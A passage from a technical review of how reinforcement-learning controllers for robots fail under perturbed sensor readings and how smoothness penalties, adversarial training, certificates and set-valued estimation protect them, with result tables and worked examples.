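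The results also show that the attacks didn't find the true worst case. By definition, no perturbation within the radius can cause more cost than the optimal highest-cost attack. But the older attack caused more cost than the highest-cost attack in Drone-Circle (42.0 against 24.1), and the highest-reward attack caused nearly twice as much in Ant-Run (120.7 against 65.6). Liu and colleagues point to the quality of the learned critics, since the gradient of an inaccurate critic leads to the wrong reading. The critic also describes the policy with correct readings, so the attack looks for the reading that would do the most harm if every later reading were correct. The figures in the table are therefore lower limits on the cost a worst-case adversary could cause.

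### Other training methods

PPO-Lagrangian isn't unusually vulnerable to these attacks. Liu and colleagues repeated them in the two car tasks against policies trained with three other safe-learning methods, FOCOPS, SAC-Lagrangian and CVPO. SAC-Lagrangian rewards the policy for unpredictable actions, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of this reward.

| Training method | Car-Run: none | Highest-cost | Highest-reward | Car-Circle: none | Highest-cost | Highest-reward |
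|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.2 | 184.0 | 184.1 | 1.3 | 38.6 | 89.2 |
| FOCOPS | 0 | 27.0 | 25.1 | 0 | 31.3 | 48.9 |
| SAC-Lagrangian, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 0.3 | 167.8 | 158.7 | 1.0 | 112.5 | 43.5 |
| SAC-Lagrangian, $\alpha = 0.0001$ | 0 | 41.9 | 15.2 | 5.2 | 84.2 | 53.0 |
| CVPO | 0 | 23.2 | 14.4 | 0 | 98.0 | 51.5 |

All of the policies exceeded the budget of 5 under both attacks, by very different amounts. In Car-Run, speed seems to account for much of the difference. The two fastest policies, with unperturbed rewards of 561 and 545, had costs of 184 and 168 under the highest-cost attack. Policies with rewards of 530 or less, including two intermediate SAC-Lagrangian settings, had costs of at most about 90. This fits the idea that distance from the limit matters, though the training methods also differ in other ways.

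More random SAC-Lagrangian policies showed no sign of being more robust to false observations in either task, although Eysenbach and Levine's theorem links random actions to robustness against changed dynamics. In Car-Run, the most random of the four settings tested did worst. The comparison is confounded because the least random policies also earned less reward.

### A bound on the damage

Liu and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the expected cost under any perturbation within the radius. Let $C_{\max}$ be the highest cost of a single step, and let $p$ be the highest probability, from any state, of entering a costly state at the next step. If the policy meets its budget with correct readings and has sensitivity $L$, measured in total variation, then

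$$J_c(\pi \circ \nu) \le \kappa + 2L\epsilon\, C_{\max}\left(\frac{1}{1-\gamma} + \frac{4\gamma L\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right)\left(p + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right),$$

where $\pi \circ \nu$ is the policy acting on the false readings.

A bound like this is useful only if it is lower than the cost of violating the constraint at every step, which is $C_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. For $\gamma = 0.99$ and $C_{\max} = 1$, that cost is 100. With $\kappa = 0$, $p = 1$ and $L\epsilon = 0.0025$, the bound is $0.005 \times 199 \times 100 = 99.5$. If $L\epsilon$ is noticeably larger, the bound exceeds 100 and gives no information about the policy's cost.

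The experiments used $\gamma = 0.995$ and a budget of 5, which lowers the threshold to about 0.0012. At a radius of 0.05, $L$ would have to be below about 0.025. Such a policy would hardly react to its surroundings, since changing the observation by a whole unit could shift its action probabilities by only 2.5 percentage points. In the earlier steering example, $L$ was about 4, which gives a bound of 2.6 million, far above the ceiling of 200.

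Liu and colleagues call the bound tight because it reduces to $\kappa$ when $\epsilon$ or $L$ is zero, but this shows only that it is right when there is no attack or the policy ignores its observations. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and the largest possible $\Delta$ of 100, the simpler bound from earlier, $L\epsilon\Delta/(1-\gamma)$, is informative up to $L\epsilon = 0.01$. That limit is four times as high as the one for Liu and colleagues' bound, but still much too small for most policies.

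The bound correctly includes policy sensitivity and perturbation size as factors that limit the damage. Liu and colleagues also interpret the term $p$ as a reason to keep a safe distance from costly states. Their experiments support that advice better than the formula does. With $\gamma = 0.99$, lowering $p$ from 1 to 0 changes the last bracket from 100 to 99, which reduces the bound on the added cost by only 1%.

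### Random noise and ordinary disturbances

Random errors did far less damage than targeted ones, but uniform noise within the same radius still pushed the mean cost above the budget in four of the six tasks. The exceptions were the two ant tasks, and in Ant-Circle the cost was 4.9, just under the budget. Even without an attacker, a sensor with an error of up to 0.05 in each number would be enough to make the car in Car-Run break its limits about 17 times per run.

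Fan and colleagues later got a similar result from the same kind of test. They added uniform noise of up to 0.1 to the observations of four policies that Liu and colleagues had released, and the mean cost per episode of up to 300 steps rose from less than 1 to between 12 and 129.

These are small networks that read a short list of numbers. Many current robots instead use a *vision-language-action model*, a large network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements for a robot arm. Researchers have tested these models mostly with ordinary disturbances, such as a moved camera, different lighting or a blurred image. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied such changes to LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which an arm handles household objects. The table shows the success rates of six of the ten model versions tested.

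| Model | Unchanged | Camera moved | Lighting changed | Sensor noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.4 | 19.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 85.8 | 76.7 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 68.2 | 51.4 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 79.6 | 79.4 |
| π0-fast | 85.5 | 66.4 | 73.0 | 75.8 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 59.1 | 25.3 |

The benchmark also changes the arm's starting pose and the positions of objects. Those changes alter the true state, so the failures they cause aren't an effect of false readings. Moving the camera changes only the picture, and it was the most damaging of the three changes in the table for all six models.

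A second camera on the arm's wrist helped a great deal. It moves with the arm, so changing the position of the main camera doesn't affect it. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 59.7% of the time with a wrist camera and 16.8% without one, although the two versions performed almost equally well under normal conditions. Three models with a wrist camera still succeeded in 43% to 67% of attempts when Fei and colleagues replaced the main camera's image with a black frame.

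Newer models have improved unevenly. The benchmark has 10,030 altered tasks, and its official rules allow training only on the unaltered ones, according to *DIVA* (2026). The method in *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) reached 98.3% success under changed lighting and 84.0% under sensor noise, but 69.7% with a moved camera. In October 2026, *ΔWAM* (2026) reported 98.2% under normal conditions and 60.9% with a moved camera, 14.9 points behind the best competitor. On this benchmark, the best models are therefore close to solving changed lighting, but even the strongest still fails about a quarter of the time when the camera is moved.

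In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven models with 22 disturbances at three strengths each. The models' average success rates ranged from 79% to 97% without disturbances and from 40% to 63% with them. The disturbances included altered instructions and delayed commands as well as bad readings, so the separate results are more useful here. With part of the image hidden, the models kept on average only 33% of their normal success rate. They kept 39% with noise in the reported position of the gripper, and 70% with changed object dynamics, which is a kind of model error. The models thus coped fairly well with altered dynamics and badly with wrong readings of their own position, but the strengths of different disturbances aren't on a common scale, so this doesn't prove that false readings are inherently worse than changed physics.

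Performance can also drop sharply as a perturbation gets stronger. OpenVLA-OFT kept 60% of its normal success rate under weak motion blur, 29% under medium blur and 2% under strong blur. Another model, TBD-VLA, kept about 68% at all three strengths. A test at only one strength could therefore make the two models look nearly equal or very different.

These benchmark scores all count completed tasks, so they don't measure safety directly. An arm that misses a cup may have done no harm. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that a robot can also complete its task while breaking its safety limits more often, which wouldn't show up in a success rate.

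### Are worst-case readings realistic?

A common objection to worst-case tests is that real sensor errors aren't chosen to do the most damage. Liu and colleagues' main attacks require access to the policy's network and its critics, and they solve an optimisation problem at every step. Targeted errors can do far more harm than random ones. In Ant-Run, random noise raised the mean cost from 1.3 to 2.2, while the highest-reward attack raised it to 121. In Fan and colleagues' tests on a real robot car, targeted perturbations forced the car off the track in 17 of 19 runs, while random ones of the same size did so in none of five. The perturbations altered the numbers that a network had extracted from the camera image, so the experiment doesn't show that anything in front of the lens could have the same effect.

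A worst-case test can also be unfair. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a robot that has to cross a narrow bridge. On open ground, the robot can lose most of its information and still recover. If an adversary completely corrupts its observations on the bridge, no policy can get it across, so we learn nothing about a policy from its failure there. Schott and colleagues argue that an attack's strength should depend on how much a mistake would matter in each state.

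This criticism is weaker against Liu and colleagues' results, because their perturbations did not make the tasks impossible. Policies they trained on perturbed readings kept the mean cost in Car-Run below 0.1 under the same attacks, while earning almost as much reward as the ordinary policies did with correct readings.

Ordinary errors are also less random than the objection implies. A misaligned camera or a badly calibrated speed sensor is wrong in the same direction at every step, so its errors don't cancel as random noise does. Liu and colleagues did not test a constant offset, but one smaller than the radius is among the perturbations their adversary could apply. Its effect could range from no harm to the worst case, depending on its direction. A designer seldom knows that direction in advance, but a worst-case limit covers all of them.

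Worst-case tests are often too mild for camera-based policies. They usually allow only a small change to each pixel, but moving a camera slightly can turn a dark pixel at the edge of an object into a bright one, which puts the image far outside the allowed set. A policy could therefore pass such a test and still fail when someone knocks the camera.

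## How can a controller be protected against perturbed observations?

A false reading causes harm when it makes the policy pick a different action and that action takes the system into an unsafe state. Designers can make the policy respond less to small changes in its readings, or train it on false readings so that it learns to keep a safety margin. They can also have the controller work out which true states are consistent with a reading and pick an action that is safe in all of them. The guarantees these methods provide differ greatly in strength, and most of the methods reduce performance somewhat when the readings are correct.

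### Penalising sharp responses

Zhang and colleagues begin with a bound on how much reward an adversary can take away. Let $D$ be the largest total variation distance between the policy's action distribution at a true state and its distribution at any reading the adversary may substitute. If no single reward is larger than $r_{\max}$ in size, the value lost from any state is at most

$$2\Big[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big]\, r_{\max}\, D.$$

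*A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) reports that this constant is slightly wrong and replaces it with $2r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$, which raises the bound by only 1% at $\gamma = 0.99$. The paper also replaces the maximum over all states with an average over the states the policy visits, which is closer to what training computes.

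The corrected bound has the same weakness as the earlier bounds on cost. A policy's return always lies between $-r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ and $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, so no adversary can reduce it by more than $2r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. The corrected bound is below that only if $D$ is less than $1-\gamma$, which is 0.01 here. In the steering example, where $L$ was about 4, a reading error of 0.05 gives $D = 0.2$, twenty times that limit.

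It does suggest what to reduce during training, though. Total variation is hard to compute for most distributions, so Zhang and colleagues use the relative entropy between the two action distributions, which limits it from above. For a policy that adds Gaussian noise of fixed covariance $\Sigma$ to an average action $\mu(s)$, this leads to the penalty

$$R = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{s} \max_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} \big(\mu(\hat{s}) - \mu(s)\big)^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} \big(\mu(\hat{s}) - \mu(s)\big),$$

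where the sum runs over the states visited in training. The learner maximises its usual objective minus $\lambda R$. In the steering example, the command changes by 1 per unit of observation and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, so a reading error of 0.05 adds 0.125 to the penalty. A policy that responded half as strongly would add only 0.031.

If a search for the worst reading $\hat{s}$ for each state starts from the true state and follows the slope, it never moves, because the slope there is zero. Zhang and colleagues either add random noise to the search or use a *convex relaxation*, which calculates bounds on the network's output that hold for all allowed readings. The relaxation overestimates the worst response, so reducing the overestimate also limits the true worst response.

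They tested the penalty on simulated walking robots with PPO, a common model-free algorithm. The table shows the mean reward with correct readings and under the strongest of five attacks, using the noisy search.

| Robot | Ordinary, correct | Ordinary, attacked | With penalty, correct | With penalty, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one leg) | 3,168 | 734 | 3,523 | 1,403 |
| Walker2d (two legs) | 4,620 | 914 | 4,912 | 2,468 |
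| Humanoid | 5,271 | 884 | 6,624 | 6,074 |

The humanoid controller trained with the penalty earned more reward under attack than the ordinary controller did with correct readings. When both had correct readings, it earned 26% more. With another algorithm, DDPG, the penalty raised the reward with correct readings from 1,487 to 2,254 for a four-legged robot and from 1,870 to 4,540 for Walker2d, while Hopper's fell slightly. Zhang and colleagues note that the gains were on robots with relatively many state variables (376 for the humanoid). A plausible explanation is that a network with that many inputs easily learns to react to irrelevant differences between readings, and the penalty discourages this.

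Smoothing can also lower the nominal reward, which is the reward without an attack. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, the same penalty cut the nominal reward of HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, from 7,117 to 3,632. Its reward under attack rose from −660 to 3,028, so the penalised runner was slow but very consistent. On Hopper, the heaviest penalty tested reduced the nominal reward to 1,436, compared with 3,705 at a better setting.

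### Adjusting the weight during training

These results depend heavily on $\lambda$, which designers usually choose by trial and error. Andam and colleagues treat $\lambda$ as a Lagrange multiplier, like the one on the cost constraint in a CMDP. The designer sets the largest share $\eta$ of its nominal reward that the policy may lose under attack. Training raises $\lambda$ when the estimated loss exceeds this share and lowers it otherwise.

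The estimate of the loss is the upper bound from the previous section. Andam and colleagues derive similar bounds for two other training penalties, Radial and WocaR-RL. Radial evaluates the training objective with the worst action probabilities that a false reading could produce. WocaR-RL favours actions that keep a high value under attack. Both bounds include the smoothness penalty as an extra term, which suggests that adding it should improve both methods. On Walker2d, adding it raised the reward under attack from 543 to 3,977 for Radial and from 185 to 4,444 for WocaR-RL.

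The table compares the fixed and adjustable weights for the smoothness penalty. Andam and colleagues tested each policy against 2,328 attackers and took the lowest result across three families of attack.

| Robot | Fixed weight, correct | Fixed weight, attacked | Adjusted, correct | Adjusted, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4,903 | 3,796 | 4,983 | 4,802 |
| Hopper | 3,555 | 1,129 | 2,276 | 1,074 |
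| Walker2d | 6,129 | 401 | 5,763 | 3,866 |

Adjusting the weight helped greatly on Walker2d and clearly on HalfCheetah. On Hopper it lowered the nominal reward by more than a third and did not improve performance under attack. Training took about 19 minutes longer than the 2.2 hours needed with a fixed weight. All the scores under attack are somewhat inflated, because Andam and colleagues trained many agents for each method and reported the one that did best under attack.

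A policy can lose more reward than its tolerance allows. The Walker2d policy, trained with a tolerance of 10%, lost 33% of its reward under the strongest attack, and the Hopper policy, with a tolerance of 20%, lost 53%. Andam and colleagues drop some terms of the bound to keep training stable, and prove only that the resulting violation is limited. The remaining terms are also very hard to satisfy. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a tolerance of 20% requires the average total variation distance to be at most 0.001, even for a policy that earns the maximum reward at every step. Few useful policies respond that little to their readings, so $\eta$ is better treated as another setting to tune. A tolerance of 20% gave the most consistent results, and tightening it to 10% cut one method's reward under attack on HalfCheetah from 4,680 to 888.

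### When a less sensitive policy does worse

Smoothing rests on the idea that a smaller response to a false reading does less harm. The balancing pole shows that this can fail. With $a = 1.2$ and a push of $-k$ times the reading, a constant reading error $\delta$ makes the pole settle at a distance from upright of

$$|x| = \frac{k}{k - 0.2}\,|\delta|.$$

| Gain $k$ | Lean per unit of reading error | Largest constant error that keeps the lean within 0.05 |
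|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.22 | 0.041 |
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 0.030 |
| 0.3 | 3.00 | 0.017 |
| 0.21 | 21.0 | 0.002 |

The policy with a gain of 0.5 is less than half as sensitive to its readings, but the pole leans 36% further. The pushes caused by false readings are smaller, but so are the corrections, and any uncorrected lean grows because the pole is unstable. The pole falls even with perfect readings if the gain is below 0.2.

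The advice is sound for a system that returns to rest by itself. With $a = 0.8$ and a gain of $k$, each unit of reading error produces a settled error of $k/(k + 0.2)$. The settled error falls from 0.85 at a gain of 1.1 to 0.71 at a gain of 0.5, and it is zero if the controller ignores its sensor.

The bound on lost value is consistent with this because it compares a policy under attack with the *same* policy under correct readings. An adversary can't reduce the value of a policy that ignores its sensor readings, but that policy drops the pole even when the readings are correct. The penalty therefore has to be combined with the ordinary reward to keep the policy from becoming too passive, and the penalty's best weight depends on how unstable the machine is. Hopper may have done so badly under the heaviest penalty partly because walking robots have to balance, though nobody tested that explanation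 directly.

### Training against a learned adversary

Adversarial training addresses the problem more directly, by training the policy on perturbed readings so that it learns to cope with them. The first attempts went badly. When Zhang and colleagues perturbed the readings in half of the training steps, the Hopper policy's reward with correct readings fell from 3,168 to 174, and the Walker2d policy learned nothing useful.

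The choice of adversary partly explains the failure. PPO learns only the value of each state, so this adversary looked for the reading with the lowest estimated value. That isn't necessarily the most harmful reading, because a reading can describe a terrible situation and still lead the policy to an action that is fine in the true state. But the same approach also failed with DDPG, even though DDPG estimates the value of each action. Hopper's reward under attack fell from 606 to 41.

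*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* uses a much stronger adversary. Once the policy is fixed, the adversary faces an ordinary MDP, so a second network can use reinforcement learning to learn how to perturb readings, and it is rewarded when the policy loses reward. This adversary found weaknesses that earlier attacks had missed. It cut the reward of the four-legged robot with the smoothness penalty to 2,511, compared with at least 3,412 under five other attacks, and it made the unprotected robot walk backwards.

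The training method, called ATLA, updates the policy and the adversary in turn. In some versions, the policy includes an LSTM, a network that carries information forward from earlier readings. The table shows the reward with correct readings, followed by the reward under the strongest of six attacks, for the median of 21 training runs.

| Robot | Ordinary | Smoothness penalty | ATLA | ATLA with memory | ATLA, memory and penalty |
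|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 / 636 | 3,705 / 1,076 | 2,559 / 976 | 3,487 / 1,224 | 3,291 / 1,772 |
| Walker2d | 4,472 / 1,086 | 4,487 / 2,908 | 3,138 / 2,213 | 3,920 / 3,219 | 3,842 / 3,239 |
| Ant (four legs) | 5,687 / −872 | 4,292 / 2,511 | 4,894 / 33 | 5,612 / 716 | 5,359 / 3,765 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 / −660 | 3,632 / 3,028 | 5,417 / 2,170 | 5,766 / 2,485 | 6,157 / 4,806 |

Without memory, ATLA did worse under attack than the smoothness penalty on all four robots. (According to the paper's text, it did better on Hopper and Walker2d, but its reported rewards there are lower.) Combining ATLA, memory and the smoothness penalty did best on every robot. On HalfCheetah, the combination also gave up much less nominal reward than the penalty alone, earning 6,157 instead of 3,632.

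The methods probably complement each other because they address different weaknesses. A neural network can respond erratically to tiny changes in its input, and the penalty suppresses this. But a policy can also follow a plan that leaves no room for error, which making a network smoother can't fix. In a small grid world with traps, the paper's policy was an exact table rather than a network, yet an adversary that could misreport the agent's position by one cell made it walk into a trap repeatedly.

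Memory helps because the policy can compare readings. In the same grid world, a controller with eight internal states almost eliminated the harm. But its designers computed it for one fixed, known adversary, which turns the problem into an ordinary POMDP. On the robots, memory made little difference without adversarial training. An LSTM policy trained only on correct readings scored −886 on HalfCheetah under attack, lower than the policy without memory.

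### Adversarial training for a cost budget

These results all concern reward, but Liu and colleagues adapted adversarial training to policies that must also stay within a cost budget. Their highest-cost or highest-reward attack perturbs the observation at every step of data collection, and the learner uses the resulting reward and cost to update the policy and the Lagrange multiplier. The perturbation radius starts small and grows, because a strong adversary at the beginning can stop the policy from exploring.

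A policy that stays within its budget under the adversary that causes the highest possible cost is formally guaranteed to stay within it under every other adversary with the same radius. The table shows the mean reward with correct readings, followed by the higher of the mean costs under the two attacks. The budget is 5.

| Task | Ordinary | Smoothness penalty | Trained against highest-cost attack | Trained against highest-reward attack |
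|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 561 / 184 | 534 / 13.8 | 506 / 0.02 | 498 / 0.04 |
| Drone-Run | 346 / 79 | 339 / 52 | 263 / 13.5 | 226 / 6.6 |
| Ant-Run | 703 / 121 | 700 / 123 | 615 / 5.3 | 596 / 1.6 |
| Car-Circle | 447 / 89 | 436 / 126 | 270 / 9.0 | 275 / 2.2 |
| Drone-Circle | 707 / 24 | 600 / 73 | 310 / 11.2 | 358 / 6.8 |
| Ant-Circle | 187 / 81 | 198 / 82 | 122 / 9.0 | 123 / 5.7 |

Adversarial training reduced the cost under attack in every task, usually by a factor of ten or more. Every policy trained with the smoothness penalty exceeded the cost limit, and in Car-Circle and Drone-Circle these policies had a higher cost under attack than ordinary policies.

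Policies trained against these attacks were much safer, but they didn't always meet the budget. Those trained against the highest-reward attack met it under both attacks in three of the six tasks, and those trained against the highest-cost attack did so only in Car-Run. The second result also shows that the guarantee doesn't hold in practice, because those policies met the budget in all six tasks under the highest-cost attack but exceeded it in five under the highest-reward attack. The highest-cost attack doesn't always find the worst readings, as its results on ordinary policies showed, so these policies didn't learn to withstand the optimal adversary.

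In the Car-Run results, the protection comes from driving more slowly. The ordinary car drives just below the speed limit, so false readings easily push it over. The adversarially trained car also speeds up under the highest-cost attack, which raises its reward from 506 to 553, but it leaves enough margin to stay within the limit.

A different version of the smoothness penalty, which uses the highest-cost attack to choose the reading it penalises, kept the car safe by making it react little to false readings. The car drove almost as fast as the ordinary one, with a reward of 552, and false readings raised the reward by only 16. Its mean cost was 3.3, within budget, and it lost less than 2% of the nominal reward. In this task, reacting little therefore lost less reward than keeping a distance from the limit. However, the method wasn't reliable. It had a cost of 91 in Car-Circle, and in Ant-Circle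 the robot hardly moved.

Training on random noise was no substitute. A car trained that way still had a cost of 184 in Car-Run.

The protected policies earn less reward when observations are unperturbed. The loss was about 10% in Car-Run, 13% to 15% in Ant-Run, 40% in Car-Circle and roughly half in Drone-Circle. Some of this loss is unavoidable, since a robot that must stay inside a narrow strip with unreliable readings has to keep away from the edges. But nobody knows the highest reward a policy could earn while staying within the safety limit under the worst readings, so we can't tell how much of the loss comes from imperfect training. Liu and colleagues also warn that the method requires a lot of computation, because it computes an attack at every step of data collection, and that it may be unstable on complex problems.

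Fan and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion about adversarial training. They tested six hardened versions of safe policies against a different attack and found that the smoothness penalty reduced the cost, while adversarial training helped inconsistently.

The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because reducing the cost is a weaker requirement than staying within a budget. In Liu and colleagues' results, the penalty cut the cost in Car-Run by more than 90% but still left it well over 5. The choice of attack probably matters too, because a policy trained against one adversary learns to withstand that adversary's readings, and Liu and colleagues' tests show the protection weakening when the attack changes. The smoothness penalty limits the policy's response to every reading within the radius, so it depends less on predicting the attack. That makes it a useful addition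 to adversarial training, but neither study supports relying on it alone to keep a policy within budget.

### Proving a lower limit on performance

An attack can show that a policy is vulnerable by finding a harmful reading, but it may miss one, so a failed attack doesn't show that the policy is safe. A certificate is a proof that covers every reading the attack could have tried.

The simplest certificates cover one decision at a time. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) reviews several. One method, CARRL, considers every true state within the perturbation radius of the reading and calculates the lowest value the network could assign to each action. It then takes the action with the highest guaranteed value. If keeping speed is worth 10 at the reading but could be worth 2 at a nearby state, while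 slowing down is worth at least 7 at every nearby state, CARRL slows down. The proof covers the network's *estimates* of future reward, so it is only as reliable as those estimates.

Another method, CROP, repeatedly adds Gaussian noise to the reading and averages each action's estimated value. These averages change gradually with the reading, so if the best action has a large lead, small reading errors are guaranteed not to change the choice. For example, if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05 and the top two actions have average values of 0.8 and 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, the choice is safe from errors up to about 0.015.

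Failing to prove that a policy is robust doesn't mean that it is vulnerable. Zhang and colleagues trained a network with the smoothness penalty to play the video game Pong from screen images. An attack that changed each pixel by at most 1/255 of its range lowered an ordinary network's score from 21, the highest possible, to −21, the lowest. The penalised network still scored 21 under the same attack, but the convex relaxation couldn't certify any of its actions.

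Certifying a whole run is harder, because one changed action alters every later state. Li and colleagues build on a method that again adds Gaussian noise, with standard deviation $\sigma$, to each reading on purpose. A false reading then only shifts the centre of the noise. If the shift has size $\epsilon$, the total variation distance between the noisy readings with and without it is at most

$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\epsilon}{2\sigma}\right) - 1,$$

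where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve. With $\sigma = 0.05$ this is 0.08 for a shift of 0.01, 0.38 for a shift of 0.05 and 0.95 for a shift of 0.2. If a run earns between 0 and 100 points, a shift of 0.01 can therefore lower the expected score by at most 8 points, whatever the policy does with the readings.

Li and colleagues' contribution is to certify a risk-averse measure instead of the expected score. For a total reward $X$, it is

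$$\frac{1}{\beta} \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta X}\big], \qquad \beta < 0.$$

A policy that earns a reward of 10 in 90% of runs and 0 in the rest has an expected reward of 9. With $\beta = -0.4$, the risk-averse measure is 5.4, because it gives rare failures more weight. Li and colleagues estimate the certified limit from sampled runs and subtract a margin for sampling error, so the limit holds with high probability.

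The policies were tested on three tasks: landing a simulated spacecraft, balancing a pole on a cart and deciding when to repair a machine. Risk-averse training generally raised the certified limit, even for the plain expected reward. For the spacecraft, the limit improved as the $\beta$ used in training went from −0.3 to −0.7, then got worse at −0.8.

The repair problem suggests why. A repair costs 2, a breakdown costs 5, and the best policy repairs the machine once its wear passes a threshold. (As printed, the paper's probabilities never let the machine reach the failed state, which is presumably a misprint.) A more cautious policy repairs earlier. If its threshold is 5 instead of 7, a machine whose wear is 7.5 but is read as 6.5 still gets repaired. A threshold that is too low wastes money on healthy machines. Li and colleagues say that caution makes the policy more likely to reach the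 same decision despite a false reading. More exactly, a false reading can still change the decision, but with the lower threshold this happens at a lower level of wear, where a missed repair does less harm. The adversarially trained car in Car-Run did the same by driving well below the speed limit.

These certificates have a serious limitation for controllers because the radius $\epsilon$ limits the *total* perturbation over a run, while the earlier sections allowed an error of that size at every step. A sensor that is wrong by 0.05 for 200 steps has a total error of about 0.71, measured as the square root of the summed squares. With $\sigma = 0.05$, the formula above then gives almost exactly 1, so the certificate is close to worthless. To keep the total at 0.05, the error at each step would have to be below 0.0035. Li and colleagues also assume in their derivation that only the first observation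 is perturbed. They justify this by noting that one false reading affects the rest of the run, and they cite earlier work that reduces more general adversaries to one that applies its whole perturbation at the start.

The certificates also concern reward, not safety cost. The same inequality would give an upper limit on expected cost, but it would allow only very small reading errors. Suppose a run can cost at most 200 and the policy's expected cost is 2 below its budget. To guarantee that the policy stays within budget, the total variation distance must be at most 0.01, which with $\sigma = 0.05$ allows a total reading error of about 0.00125. The deliberate noise can also use up the budget before any error occurs, as random noise did for the ordinary car in Car-Run.

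### Bounding the true state

The methods so far treat a reading as if it described a single state. *Set-valued estimation* keeps track of every state that the readings allow. Suppose the pole's sensor is never wrong by more than 0.04 and the pole starts within its limit of 0.05. If the first reading is 0.04, the true lean is between 0 and 0.05. A push of $-0.03$ turns that range into

$$1.2 \times [0,\ 0.05] - 0.03 = [-0.03,\ 0.03].$$

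If the next reading is 0.01, the lean could be anywhere from $-0.03$ to $0.05$ based on the sensor alone. The prediction rules out everything above $0.03$, which narrows the width of the range from 0.08 to 0.06.

A controller that always pushes the middle of this range to zero can guarantee safety. The range is never wider than 0.08, so the next lean is never more than $1.2 \times 0.04 = 0.048$ from upright. The simple controller with a gain of 1.1 reaches 0.049 in the worst case. The improvement is small here because one sensor already measures the only state variable directly.

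A second sensor makes the method more useful by narrowing the range of possible leans. Suppose one sensor reads 0.03 with an error of up to 0.05, and another reads $-0.01$ with an error of up to 0.04. Together they place the lean between $-0.02$ and $0.03$, and the controller can keep the next lean within 0.03. With the first sensor alone, the next lean could be 0.06, past the limit. If the two ranges didn't overlap, at least one of the assumed error limits would be wrong.

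The prediction depends on the model, so parameter uncertainty adds to the effect of observation perturbation. If $a$ could be anything from 1.1 to 1.3, a lean within 0.03 of upright leads to a next lean within 0.039 instead of 0.036. More training data helps by narrowing this range.

Barrier functions can use the same idea. In the earlier barrier example, a system at 0.7 could advance by at most 0.15, half of its remaining distance to the limit of 1.0. A *measurement-robust* barrier requires the condition to hold for every position consistent with the reading. If the reading is 0.7 with an error of up to 0.05, the true position could be 0.75, so the largest safe advance is 0.125. The system then never passes the limit, as long as the error stays within that range.

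This guarantee is stronger than any the training methods can offer, because it doesn't depend on finding the worst reading or on how the network behaves. Its main drawback is that the system can no longer come closer than about 0.05 to its limit, even with perfect readings. The condition can also be impossible to meet, as it is for the pole when its sensor could be wrong by 0.05. The designer then needs a better sensor or a wider limit.

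The guarantee also requires a hard limit on the reading error. A manufacturer may be able to state one for a position sensor. For a network that estimates position from camera images, any limit is based on test images, and a dirty lens or unfamiliar weather can push the error past it.

When a reading is obviously wrong, the controller can replace it with the prediction. Suppose the previous step puts the pole's lean within 0.036 of upright, and the sensor suddenly reads 0.5. Acting on that reading with a gain of 1.1 would push the pole far past its limit. If the controller discards the reading and doesn't push, the next lean is at most 0.043, which is still safe. But the range grows by a fifth at every step without a usable reading, so a second bad reading in a row could let the lean reach 0.052, which is past the limit. A system that returns to rest by itself could go much longer without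 a usable reading. This repair also misses errors small enough to look normal. A sensor that always reads 0.04 too high never leaves the predicted range, and only the safety margin protects against it.

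## What should be checked before a learned controller is deployed?

A safety margin has to cover model error and reading error at the same time, so designers need two error budgets before a machine goes into use. The *model budget* limits how far the real machine may differ from the model. For the balancing pole, it might require the constant $a$ to lie between 1.1 and 1.3. The *reading budget* limits how far a reading may be from the true value while the machine runs. For example, it might require that the sensor never misread the pole's lean by more than 0.036.

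The budgets for model error and sensor error need different evidence. For model error, engineers can compare the model's predictions with recorded transitions that were not used to fit it, then add an allowance for later changes such as worn tyres. For sensor error, they can compare the finished machine's sensors with a more accurate instrument under the machine's operating conditions. A claim that "the data are accurate to 2%" can't be used for either budget until it is clear whether "the data" means the recorded transitions or the sensor readings during operation.

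### Why the budgets need a joint test

With a gain of 1.1, the pole stays within its limit of 0.05 if every $a$ in the model budget satisfies

$$|a - 1.1| \times 0.05 + 1.1\,\epsilon \le 0.05,$$

where $\epsilon$ is the largest reading error. If $a$ is exactly 1.2, the tolerable reading error is 0.041. If $a$ may lie anywhere from 1.1 to 1.3, it drops to 0.036.

Suppose the sensor can be off by 0.04. The controller passes a test of the model budget with perfect readings. It also passes a test of the sensor error with $a = 1.2$, where the pole settles at a lean of 0.049. But with $a = 1.3$ and the same sensor error, the pole settles at a lean of 0.055, which exceeds the limit.

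For a policy with a cost budget, the joint requirement is

$$\max_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \; \max_{\nu} \; J_c(\pi \circ \nu, P) \le \kappa,$$

where $\nu$ ranges over all false readings within the reading budget. The most harmful readings can change with the kernel, so a tester has to search for them again under each kernel. In practice, this means picking a range of masses and frictions, say, and attacking the policy in each version of the simulator. The worst version may be in the middle of the range, so testing only the extremes isn't enough.

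### Measuring how much error a policy tolerates

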